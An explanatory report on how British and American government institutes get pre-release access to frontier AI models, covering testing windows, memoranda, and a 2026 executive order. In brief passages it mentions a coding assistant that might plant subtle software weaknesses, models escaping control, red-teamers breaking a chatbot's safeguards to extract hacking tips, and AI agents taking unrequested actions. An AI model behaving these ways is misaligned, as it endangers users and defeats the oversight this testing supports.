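# Pre-deployment access to AI models as an early warning for governments

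## What advance notice of a new AI model means

In pre-deployment testing, people outside the company that developed an artificial intelligence (AI) model test it before the company releases it. Since 2023 the leading developers have let government institutes in Britain and the United States test some of their models before release, mostly under voluntary agreements. One reason governments want this access is early warning. If a new model can help an amateur break into a hospital's computers, a minister would want to know before amateurs can use it. How much warning the minister gets depends on when the testers received the model, how long their work took, how quickly the result reached the minister, and what counts as the model's release.

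### From training to public release

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, though no sharp line separates them from the rest. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) loosely defines a frontier model as one that comes close to or exceeds the average capabilities of the best existing models, and that differs from other models in scale, design or its mix of abilities and behaviour. Both parts of the definition matter for risk, because a more capable model can do more things, including harmful ones, and researchers understand a new kind of model less well than an old one. Developers don't choose a model's abilities one by one. The model acquires them in training, and some surprise the people who trained it, so someone has to test the finished model to find out what it can do.

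To train a model, thousands of specialised chips process a vast body of text and other data, often for months, gradually adjusting the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output). The developer saves copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Testers can examine these checkpoints, though they may differ from the version that customers eventually get. The developer then trains the raw model further on chosen examples and tasks, so that it follows instructions, uses tools and refuses dangerous requests. Shevlane and colleagues warned that test results from the end of a long development process will probably reveal little about the raw model, especially after safety training.

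Staff inside the company often use a model before any customer does, for instance to write code. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that even this internal use could call for testing beforehand, since a highly capable coding assistant might plant subtle weaknesses in software. The developer may then give the model to trusted partner organisations before the general public. Public release comes last, either as a service on computers the developer controls or as weights that anyone can download. If a warning comes after release, the developer can restrict a service or shut it off, but it cannot recall weights that others have already copied.

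The same paper recommends that developers widen access gradually as evidence of safety builds up, and keep testing after release because users will find applications that no tester thought of. It also recommends new tests before any update that might raise the risk, such as more training on user data or a connection to new tools. One model can therefore go through the last stages more than once. A developer can also skip a stage, or combine two by releasing the model to partners and the public on the same day.

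### The British and American testers

In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, does the testing. It grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development surprised even them, according to a New York Times report carried by The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In November 2023 the government turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into what it then called the AI Safety Institute. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI, according to the UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023).

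The institute took its present name on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, said in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. By May 2026 AISI had roughly 100 employees, drawn from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and The Star reported that it had £360 million in government backing.

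In the same week, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) announced an American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The rhetoric changed, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complaining of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but the centre kept its testing role. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, above all in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. By October 2026 it had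 been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though CAISI remains the more familiar abbreviation. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost the same duties.

The US center for AI safety is allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. In November 2026 the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

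Neither institute can make a developer hand over a model. The British government said at the outset that its institute was not a regulator and would not be responsible for release decisions, and the AI Safety Institute (2024) described its work as a "supplementary layer of oversight" to the companies' own. The Star reported that AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained, so they have little independent means of knowing that a new one is coming. The American centre's list of duties includes the word "voluntary" under both of its later names. The dates discussed below therefore depend on developers' cooperation, on terms set out in their agreements with the institutes.

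### How testing came to count as early warning

The idea that tests of a model could serve as an alarm emerged in the first half of 2023, and Shevlane and colleagues gave the fullest early account of it. They came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research groups. One of them, Jade Leung, then at OpenAI, later became AISI's chief technology officer. The researchers were concerned with extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. They described two kinds of test. The first checks for dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software or assisting with a biological weapon. The second measures alignment, meaning whether the model is inclined to use such capabilities harmfully. As a rule of thumb, they proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to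 cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it behaves badly on its own.

The paper proposed looking for warning signs at every stage of a model's development. Before a large training run, developers would study weaker models and try to forecast what the bigger one could do. During the run, they would test the model at regular intervals. Before release, they would give outside researchers and auditors access, possibly for a required minimum period. They would report worrying results to other developers, third parties or regulators. *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023), a post for a wider audience, called this an "early warning system", and the term is still used.

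Six months later governments took up the idea. The first AI Safety Summit was held at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the second day the leaders of ten countries and the European Union met companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. In the resulting text, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments recognised that they had an increasing role in seeing that outside evaluations take place, before and after deployment. They planned to share the outcomes with other countries where a model would be in use, if they could do so safely. The UK Government, as chair of the summit, described the result more strongly, as an agreement on state-led testing of the next generation of models before release. *Safety Testing* is the better guide to what the companies had taken on, since it set no minimum period of access and no penalty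 for a company that declined. In the UK Government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak thanked the companies for agreeing to deepen Britain's "privileged access" to their models, a phrase that implies they could withdraw that access.

In its founding paper, the AI Safety Institute (AISI) also wrote of early warning, but cautioned that tests might not reveal the full extent of a model's capabilities. By February 2024 it had begun testing models before release. It could not test every model, so it chose among them by estimated risk, based on how much computation went into training and how widely the developer meant to make the model available. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), the institute counted government preparedness among the main benefits of independent tests.

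In the scheme set out in the 2023 research paper, the developer is usually the first to receive a warning, and can gain time by pausing the training run, retraining the model or delaying the launch. A government institute without power over release has to work to the developer's schedule, so what the government can do with a warning depends on how long before release it arrives.

Some benefits of testing do not depend on the length of the notice. In the spring of 2026, an AISI team that simulates attacks broke through the safeguards of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips. The team shares such findings with the companies, which try to fix the fault and report back. A fix makes the model safer even if no minister hears of it, so this benefit can be measured separately from early warning.

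### Measuring the warning

Three dates are enough to do so. Let A be the day on which the testers get working access, meaning that they can run their tests on the model rather than merely hold a promise of it. Let M be the day on which a minister learns of a finding; in the United States the equivalent is a cabinet secretary or a senior White House official. Let R be the day of release. Then

- the testing window is R − A;
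- the notice to ministers is R − M.

A long window does not guarantee long notice, because testing, checking the results and passing them up the hierarchy all take time. That time is M − A, and subtracting it from the window gives the notice, R − M = (R − A) − (M − A). In October 2024 the AI Security Institute estimated that even its lightest round of automated tests, which takes a few days to run, would take one to two weeks with quality control and reporting included. A three-week window would then give a minister one or two weeks' notice at best, and less if the first results called for a closer look.

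Notice can also be negative: R − M is below zero if the minister hears after the release. The finding may still be valuable, but it is no longer advance warning. Sometimes no timetable could prevent this. Shevlane and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that asking it to reason step by step could raise its performance significantly. Nobody could have reported that ability to a minister before release, because nobody knew of it. Notice can also be longer than the window, because a developer might tell a minister about a model's abilities before any government tester has access to it, which puts M before A.

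Whether a given notice is long enough depends on what the minister would do with it. If a response takes time T, a warning is useful for that response only if R − M is at least as long as T. A telephone call to the developer's chief executive takes an hour. Advice to hospitals and power companies to install particular security updates might take days to issue and weeks to take effect, and replacing old software that has no updates can take years. Ten days' notice is ample for the telephone call but far too short for replacing the software. Leung told the New York Times that the speed of the technology relative to the governments that have to respond to it kept her up at night. In these terms, she was worried that T is large and R − M is small. Even when there is enough time, the warning helps only if the finding is correct and the minister has some power to act on it.

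So far R has stood for a single day, but models are released in stages, so R could be any of several days. In an invented example, a company's own staff start using a new model on day 0. AISI gets working access on day 10, and a minister hears the result on day 24. Trusted partners receive the model on day 31 and the public on day 61.

| What counts as release | R | Testing window (R − A) | Notice to ministers (R − M) |
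|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | day 0 | −10 days | −24 days |
| Trusted partners | day 31 | 21 days | 7 days |
| Public | day 61 | 51 days | 37 days |

If the response takes two weeks, the same warning leaves enough time before the public release, but the response will be ready a week after partners get access and more than three weeks after internal use begins.

The length of notice is hard to measure in real cases too. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from the public, for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI had access to the model and published its findings six days after the announcement, but before any public release. Ministers may have heard well before publication, so their notice can't be calculated from these dates.

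Which R to use depends on the harm in question. For fraudsters and amateur hackers, the public release is the natural choice, since they have no access until then. That date is too late for theft. Shevlane and colleagues listed hostile states, company insiders and the model itself among the threats that a developer's security has to withstand, and all of these can do damage while the model is still in internal use. Release to trusted partners is harder to classify because it can both increase and reduce risk. Each new partner is another place from which a model might leak or escape control. But partners that maintain widely used software can find and repair its flaws in the weeks before the public release, so a minister who has arranged for this may want them to have the model as early as possible.

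## The agreements under which developers share unreleased models

When testers get working access to a model depends on its developer's agreement with a government. Most of these agreements are memoranda of understanding, short documents that record what two parties intend to do together and are usually not legally binding. The American memoranda on testing before release do not appear to be public, so outsiders have to rely on announcements. Britain has published three memoranda in full, but they deal mostly with other subjects, and only Google DeepMind's contains a promise of access to frontier models.

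### The American agreements of 2024 and 2026

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, the first of their kind between the American government and AI companies. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum creates a framework for the institute to receive access to "major new models" before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to measure dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give each company feedback on possible safety improvements.

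The announcement's only words on timing are "prior to", which a developer could satisfy by handing over a model either an hour or two months before launch. It is also unclear who decides which models count as major, and whether testers get the version that customers will use or an earlier checkpoint. The feedback goes to the companies, and the announcement doesn't mention a report to ministers. The memoranda themselves may settle some of this.

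The institute, by then called CAISI, later renegotiated both agreements. It disclosed this on 5 May 2026, when it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. A spokesperson confirmed that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Neither announcement specifies which terms changed, so an outsider can't tell whether the testers gained or lost time.

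The 2026 announcement gives more detail about testing conditions, including that developers "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers who receive only the protected version have to spend part of a short testing window getting past its safeguards before they can measure anything else. But "frequently" describes a habit, so a developer could still supply only the protected version of a particular model.

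The agreements also support testing in classified settings. Officials who know how a real weapon works, or which government systems have unrepaired flaws, can't type that knowledge into a company's ordinary service. In a classified setting, they can use it to judge whether a model's answers are accurate enough to be dangerous. But fewer people are allowed to read a classified result, and outsiders can't check it.

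NIST adds that evaluators from across government may take part, and that they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes on AI and national security. Some of the officials who would have to respond to a finding may therefore hear of it while tests are still running, which could shorten the time between evaluators getting working access and a minister learning the result. But the announcement does not identify anyone whose job is to tell a cabinet secretary, and reporting lines can change without a new agreement. By November 2026 the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

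Publication also seems to be at the government's discretion. Congress began asking about the halt in the centre's publications in August 2026, according to N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, a Spanish-language version of the same Associated Press story. It is unknown whether the memoranda allow, require or restrict publication.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed "more than 40" evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. This is the best public measure of how useful the agreements have been, but it is a rough one. NIST gives the figure right after a sentence about evaluations before release, assessments after release and other research, so the 40 may not all be tests of unreleased models. The total may also include CAISI's published evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which Axios noted. NIST doesn't list the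 models or dates with the figure, so CAISI could have had long notice of a few models and none of many others.

Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes agreements with CAISI and AISI under which the company and the institutes will test its frontier models and assess their safeguards. Microsoft and CAISI, the US institute, will also develop shared methods, datasets and procedures for adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. Microsoft compares this to stress-testing airbags and brakes. The statement that Microsoft will hand over models before launch comes from NIST. Microsoft's post does not mention this and gives no timetable.

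Microsoft's post suggests why a company would sign such an agreement voluntarily. Microsoft argues that only bodies such as CAISI and AISI, and the agencies they work with, have the expertise needed to test for national security risks. A developer can't easily hire people who are allowed to tell it whether its model could help build a weapon.

### The British memoranda

AISI had been testing unreleased models for about a year before Britain published its first memorandum with a developer, so its early access must have had another basis. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express, October 2026) describes voluntary agreements with major developers under which AISI receives models before deployment. In September 2026, AISI's director had referred to "long-standing arrangements to test models" in a letter quoted in Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic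 could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*. The terms of those arrangements do not appear to be public.

Each published memorandum is between a company and AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The memoranda cover economic growth and public services at least as much as security.

Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the first memorandum on 13 February 2025. Most of DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is about using AI in government services, supporting start-ups and securing supply chains. In the one sentence about AISI, the company and the department agree to continue their research collaboration with the institute "to understand the capabilities and security risks of AI systems", and to work together to reduce the risks.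 The memorandum has no clause on access to any model, released or unreleased. Under the heading of situational awareness, Anthropic offers data on how people use its models, but such data can only describe models already in use.

OpenAI's memorandum followed on 21 July 2025, in more tentative language. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agree to improve understanding of capabilities and security risks. This "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI, and work to deepen knowledge "across government" of how capabilities and risks are changing. The phrase "across government" is the closest any of the three memoranda comes to specifying who in government should learn of the testers' findings, but this work is only a possibility and does not extend to unreleased models.

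Google DeepMind went further in December 2025. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company will give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". It will also exchange more technical information with the institute, including indicators of accelerating AI progress and emerging security risks. The government could use these indicators to spot a general trend even without access to the next model. The memorandum runs for 36 months from the last signature, while the other two have no stated duration.

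It is hard to tell how much earlier "priority" access would be. Elsewhere in the memorandum, British scientists get "priority access" to Google DeepMind's tools for scientific research, a use of the phrase unrelated to pre-launch safety tests. AISI's priority could mean access before release, or only access ahead of other outside researchers. "Technical access" is equally vague. It might mean sending questions to a finished model or examining a checkpoint with its safeguards removed.

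On the same day, AISI and Google DeepMind announced a second memorandum, devoted to research. Google DeepMind's *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) describes its subject as foundational security and safety research. The institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists among the first topics monitoring a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out before an answer, and studying AI's effect on the economy. The institute presents this work as building on two years of collaboration, including tests of frontier models, which again suggests an older testing arrangement. The text of the research memorandum does not seem to be public either, nor does that of the agreement Microsoft announced with AISI in May 2026. Microsoft describes that agreement as research on methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities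 and safeguards, and on how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations.

The two governments also signed a memorandum with each other in 2024, agreeing that their institutes would jointly develop tests for the most advanced models, share information and exchange staff, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. In principle, ministers in one country could therefore get a warning from a finding in the other. Whether they could in practice would depend partly on the confidentiality terms each developer had set, which are not public.

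### The White House and Seoul commitments

Before any of these memoranda, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, made broader public commitments. They agreed these voluntary commitments with the White House in July 2023. The companies promised to have their systems tested before release, partly by independent experts, for risks including cyber-attacks and biological weapons, and to share information about dangerous capabilities with governments and one another. The commitments applied to generative models more powerful than any then on the market, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation covered much the same issues.

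None of those commitments entitled a government to test a model itself, since a company could choose its own consultants as the independent experts. By August 2024, the commitments had 16 signatories. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* says the new memoranda went deeper than the commitments because they allowed for model review and collaboration between companies and the government.

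In May 2024, 16 companies, including some from the first group, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Some were based outside the United States, including Samsung, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and to publish a framework setting out the thresholds at which it would consider those risks intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The Seoul commitments went further than the White House list on what a company should do about a bad result, but each company set its own thresholds and judged whether its models had crossed them.

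The Seoul text is looser on outside testing. Companies should consider the results of evaluations "as appropriate", and the possible evaluators include independent organisations and the company's "home government", meaning the government of the country where it is headquartered. For OpenAI and Anthropic, that country is the United States. Britain co-hosted the summit but has no equivalent standing under the text unless the American government deems AISI an appropriate body.

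The table compares the two sets of commitments with the three British memoranda. None of the five texts sets a minimum notice or a penalty for developers that fail to comply.

| Published text | Testing by a government | Models covered | Who may see the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Not promised; independent experts do part of the testing | Generative models more powerful than those on the market in mid-2023 | The public, through reports on significant new models; governments and other companies, through information sharing |
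| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Companies consider results from home governments, among others, "as appropriate" | Frontier models; no versions specified | The public, with exceptions; home governments and other trusted bodies for sensitive details |
| UK and Anthropic, February 2025 | No access clause; research with AISI continues | Not specified | Not specified |
| UK and OpenAI, July 2025 | No access clause; an information-sharing programme is possible | Not specified | Possibly officials "across government" |
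| UK and Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "Priority technical access" for AISI | Frontier models; no versions specified | Not specified |

Such a table may make the American agreements look better or worse than they are, because their texts are not available. NIST says the 2026 agreements were drafted with the flexibility to respond quickly to advances in AI, which suggests that they have no rigid schedule. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the administration had also not released its newer framework for voluntary testing, which it finalised in August following the executive order of June 2026.

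### Memorandum, contract and statute

In a contract, each side normally promises something in return for something else, and both intend the bargain to be enforceable in court. A memorandum can be a contract if the parties word it that way. All three British memoranda state that they are voluntary and "not legally binding". The Australian Government (2026) and Anthropic describe the memorandum they signed in April 2026 as a statement of intent that is "not intended to have legal effect". *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) calls the American memoranda of 2024 non-legally binding agreements.

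Suppose a developer agrees to give AISI 30 days with every new model, then gives it five. Under a memorandum, the government can complain publicly or privately, which may embarrass the developer. Under a contract, the government could sue, but the usual remedy would be damages, and 25 days of lost warning are hard to value in money. A court order delaying the release would be more useful, but the government would have to know about the launch early enough to obtain one beforehand.

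The British memoranda are also "without prejudice" to any binding agreements, meaning they do not affect them. AISI may well have signed some, because a company that shares an unreleased product would ordinarily want an enforceable promise of secrecy. Such a promise could restrict which officials see the results. Testers may therefore be legally required to keep a finding confidential, with no matching requirement for the developer to give them the next model. The public texts neither confirm this nor rule it out.

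A statute differs from both because it applies to every company that meets its definition, whether or not the company consents. It can also carry fines or forbid a release, and its text is public. The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in November 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release for a 30-day evaluation, which the government could extend by another 30 days, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The bill would also bind the government, since a developer could go ahead if officials missed their deadline. The June 2026 executive order also mentions a period of up to 30 days, but on a voluntary basis.

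Memoranda have the advantage of speed. AISI was testing models within months of its founding, without waiting for Parliament, and CAISI could revise its agreements when the administration's priorities changed. Officials also rely on developers for cooperation that is hard to compel, such as removing a model's safeguards or helping testers run it properly. In August 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

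That ease of revision also makes a memorandum a weak basis for planning. A hospital regulator or an energy ministry that plans for three weeks' notice cannot hold anyone to that if the next model arrives with three days' notice. By October, after reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending an American review, Narayan was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest generation. But according to The Indian Express, he also said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

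## The US order of June 2026 and its thirty-day access period

None of the published agreements specifies how many days a government gets with an unreleased model. Executive Order 14409, an instruction to federal agencies that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets a thirty-day access period, but only for models with advanced cyber capabilities whose developers agree to take part. The early-access provisions are in section 3 of the order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

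Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* describes the order as a notable departure for an administration that had revoked its predecessor's AI order on its first day in office. Officials had changed their thinking because models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could find and exploit large numbers of serious software flaws on their own. This would explain why section 3 deals only with cyber capabilities, while CAISI's duties also include biology and chemical weapons.

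### From a developer's question to a designation

The procedure begins with the developer, who can ask the government under section 3 whether a model "under development" is a covered frontier model, meaning one whose cyber capabilities pass a certain threshold. The test is classified, so the developer can't work out the answer alone. A note from the law firm Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, advises developers of models with significant cyber capabilities to expect that they will have to talk to the government.

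Developers do not have to ask, though. If a developer believes its model falls short of the threshold, or would rather not find out, section 3 gives officials no power to make it submit the model. The developer also chooses when to ask. It could ask during training, months before launch, but the order sets no deadline, so waiting until the week before launch would also comply.

The next step is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. The order gave three departments 60 days to develop one: the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA). They had to consult the Commerce Department, among others. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that in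 the signed order the commerce secretary acts "through" the director of NIST, a phrase missing from an earlier draft described by Politico. NIST, CAISI's parent institute, therefore has a formal role, but only as a body to consult.

Either the government gets some access to the model before designating it, so that it can run the benchmark, or the developer runs the benchmark itself, which would require its staff to see classified material. The order doesn't specify which, or set a time limit for this stage. It is also unclear whether days spent on the benchmark count towards the 30 days of access. If they do, a slow benchmark would leave less time to examine in detail what the model can do.

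The director of the NSA, the intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, makes the final decision. The order is slightly ambiguous about what the director decides. The agencies are to determine "the threshold" for designating a model, and "such a determination" is the director's to make. Read strictly, this means the director sets the threshold, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes it. Washington Technology and Mondaq say the director decides which models meet the threshold. In practice the director probably does both.

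Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that this power went to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The choice has some advantages for early warning. The NSA knows a great deal about attacks on computer networks, and its director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. If the consultation requirement applies to individual models, several senior officials would learn before a model's launch that it had passed the threshold. The public descriptions of CAISI's agreements contain no comparable requirement. But a designation is only a yes or a no, and an official deciding which hospitals or power companies to warn would need to know much more about what the model can do.

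### What the thirty days measure

Once the NSA has designated a model, the developer can give the government access for "up to 30 days" before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The order sets no minimum, so a developer that gave the government access only one day before partners received the model would still comply.

The government's access period ends when the model goes to trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. The text of the order supports this reading, as does Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), which describes government access followed by a narrower release to partners instead of an immediate broad one. Breaking Defense (2026) wrote that companies would give agencies and selected partners access for 30 days "prior to publication", which suggests that both groups would receive the model together.

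If A is again the day testers get working access and R the day of public release, let P be the day trusted partners receive the model. The testing window before public release then has two parts:

R − A = (P − A) + (R − P).

The order sets a maximum of 30 days for the first part, P − A, and no length for the second. Under the order, the government could have a model for 30 days and partners could then have it for another 30, making the window before public release 60 days. The company could also give the government the model for five days and then release it to partners and the public together, making the window five days. The end date is also the developer's own "plan", which it can move earlier or later.

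The order does not define trusted partners, as Latham & Watkins point out, although the word "other" implies that the government is one of them. The developer and the government are to choose the rest together, to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities might benefit, since Section 2 directs CISA to help them get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The section also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

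These measures would let the government act on a warning. During its 30 days of access, it could learn what kinds of flaws the model finds, and partners could then start repairs before the model's public release. Repairs can take longer than 30 days, so the length of the partner stage may matter as much as the length of the government stage.

Only cyber capability determines whether a model is a covered frontier model, so a model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify, regardless of what CAISI's biologists found. The government would have to rely on CAISI's agreements to learn about it.

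### What a developer can refuse

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, "preclearance" or permit for developing or releasing a model. A developer can decline to take part without legal penalty. A developer that does take part can still release its model on schedule, even if the NSA tells it that the model is the best hacking tool the agency has ever tested.

The order gives the developer little protection in return. It provides for "appropriate" safeguards for confidentiality and intellectual property, but according to Mondaq, the details, including how officials would protect a model's weights, were to come later. Under Section 5, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a company whose secrets leaked would have to rely on another law or a separate contract.

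Mondaq also doubts that participation is as voluntary as the order makes it sound. A company that refuses may damage its reputation and attract national security scrutiny. The clause against licensing limits only what officials can do under section 3, while section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration apparently used one of those powers to restrict a model already on the market.

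### How 90 days became 30

The government first considered a 90-day review, according to Mondaq, while companies reportedly wanted 14 days. Trump was due to sign an order in May but postponed it. *Trump Signs AI Executive Order on Cybersecurity and Model Review*, from the minor news site LeoDex, reports that he feared parts of the proposal would slow American developers and weaken the country's position against China. A 90-day review would take up a large part of a flagship model's commercial life if the company launches a new one every few months. But the cut to 30 days leaves the government much less time to get old systems repaired, and it may not get even that long because the order sets no minimum.

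Some technology executives praised the order as a balance between safety and innovation. De Mooy, a critic of how the administration has carried it out, accepts its premise in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). For decades, governments have reviewed dual-use technologies (those with both civilian and military uses) before release, and she considers AI models with advanced cyber capabilities to be dual-use.

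De Mooy objects to the secrecy. American export rules long stated publicly the key length, in bits, above which a company needed permission to export encryption. Officials kept their methods of assessment classified, but a company could look up the limit and tell whether it needed permission. De Mooy wants an equivalent for AI, such as a public list of the capabilities that trigger a review. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that without one, the government can widen or narrow its review without telling anyone.

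Publishing a threshold would also have drawbacks. The length of a key is a single number, whereas a model's skill at hacking depends on the task, the tools and how hard the testers try. A developer that knew the exact tasks could also adjust a model to score just below the limit. De Mooy's proposal largely avoids this second problem because the tests would stay classified, and only a rougher public screen would tell developers whether to expect a review. The public screen would also help outsiders, such as a hospital regulator, judge which future models are likely to come with advance notice.

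### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Constantin (2026) reported on 3 August, in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, that they had met the deadline but that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. An official told CBS News that the White House would discuss the framework with industry at a meeting that Tuesday, according to WCBI's *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

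Some companies therefore know more than the public does. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported on 9 September that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework. Developers of open-source models had mostly not received the preview given to bigger companies. This is awkward for early warning because governments most need advance notice from developers who publish their models' weights, which nobody can recall after release.

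The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points as unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. At a White House meeting in November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials discussed testing under the June order, according to *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, Shorouk News' Arabic-language account of a Bloomberg report. Participation was still voluntary. There is no sign that the White House has published the framework since.

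On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA also issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent, during training or evaluation, takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. The NSA's contribution came from its Super Intelligence Security Center, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. It is not publicly known whether this centre also runs the classified benchmark, how many models the NSA has designated, or how long it has had any of them.

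### Claude Fable 5

Two major launches took place while the agencies were still writing the framework. On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the American government, AISI and several private organisations helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, for thousands of hours in total. The statement doesn't break down those hours or say when each government got access. Nothing in the public record shows that these tests delayed the launch, or that the NSA designated the model or used a 30-day access period.

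On 12 June, three days after the release, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees and, as SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported, citizens of allied countries. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. An American official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

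The government did not publish the directive or its legal basis at the time. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the directive most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately notify a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Officials have often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China, but no earlier letter had barred every foreign national from a product. These licence requirements are compulsory, and nothing in the June order prevented the government from imposing them.

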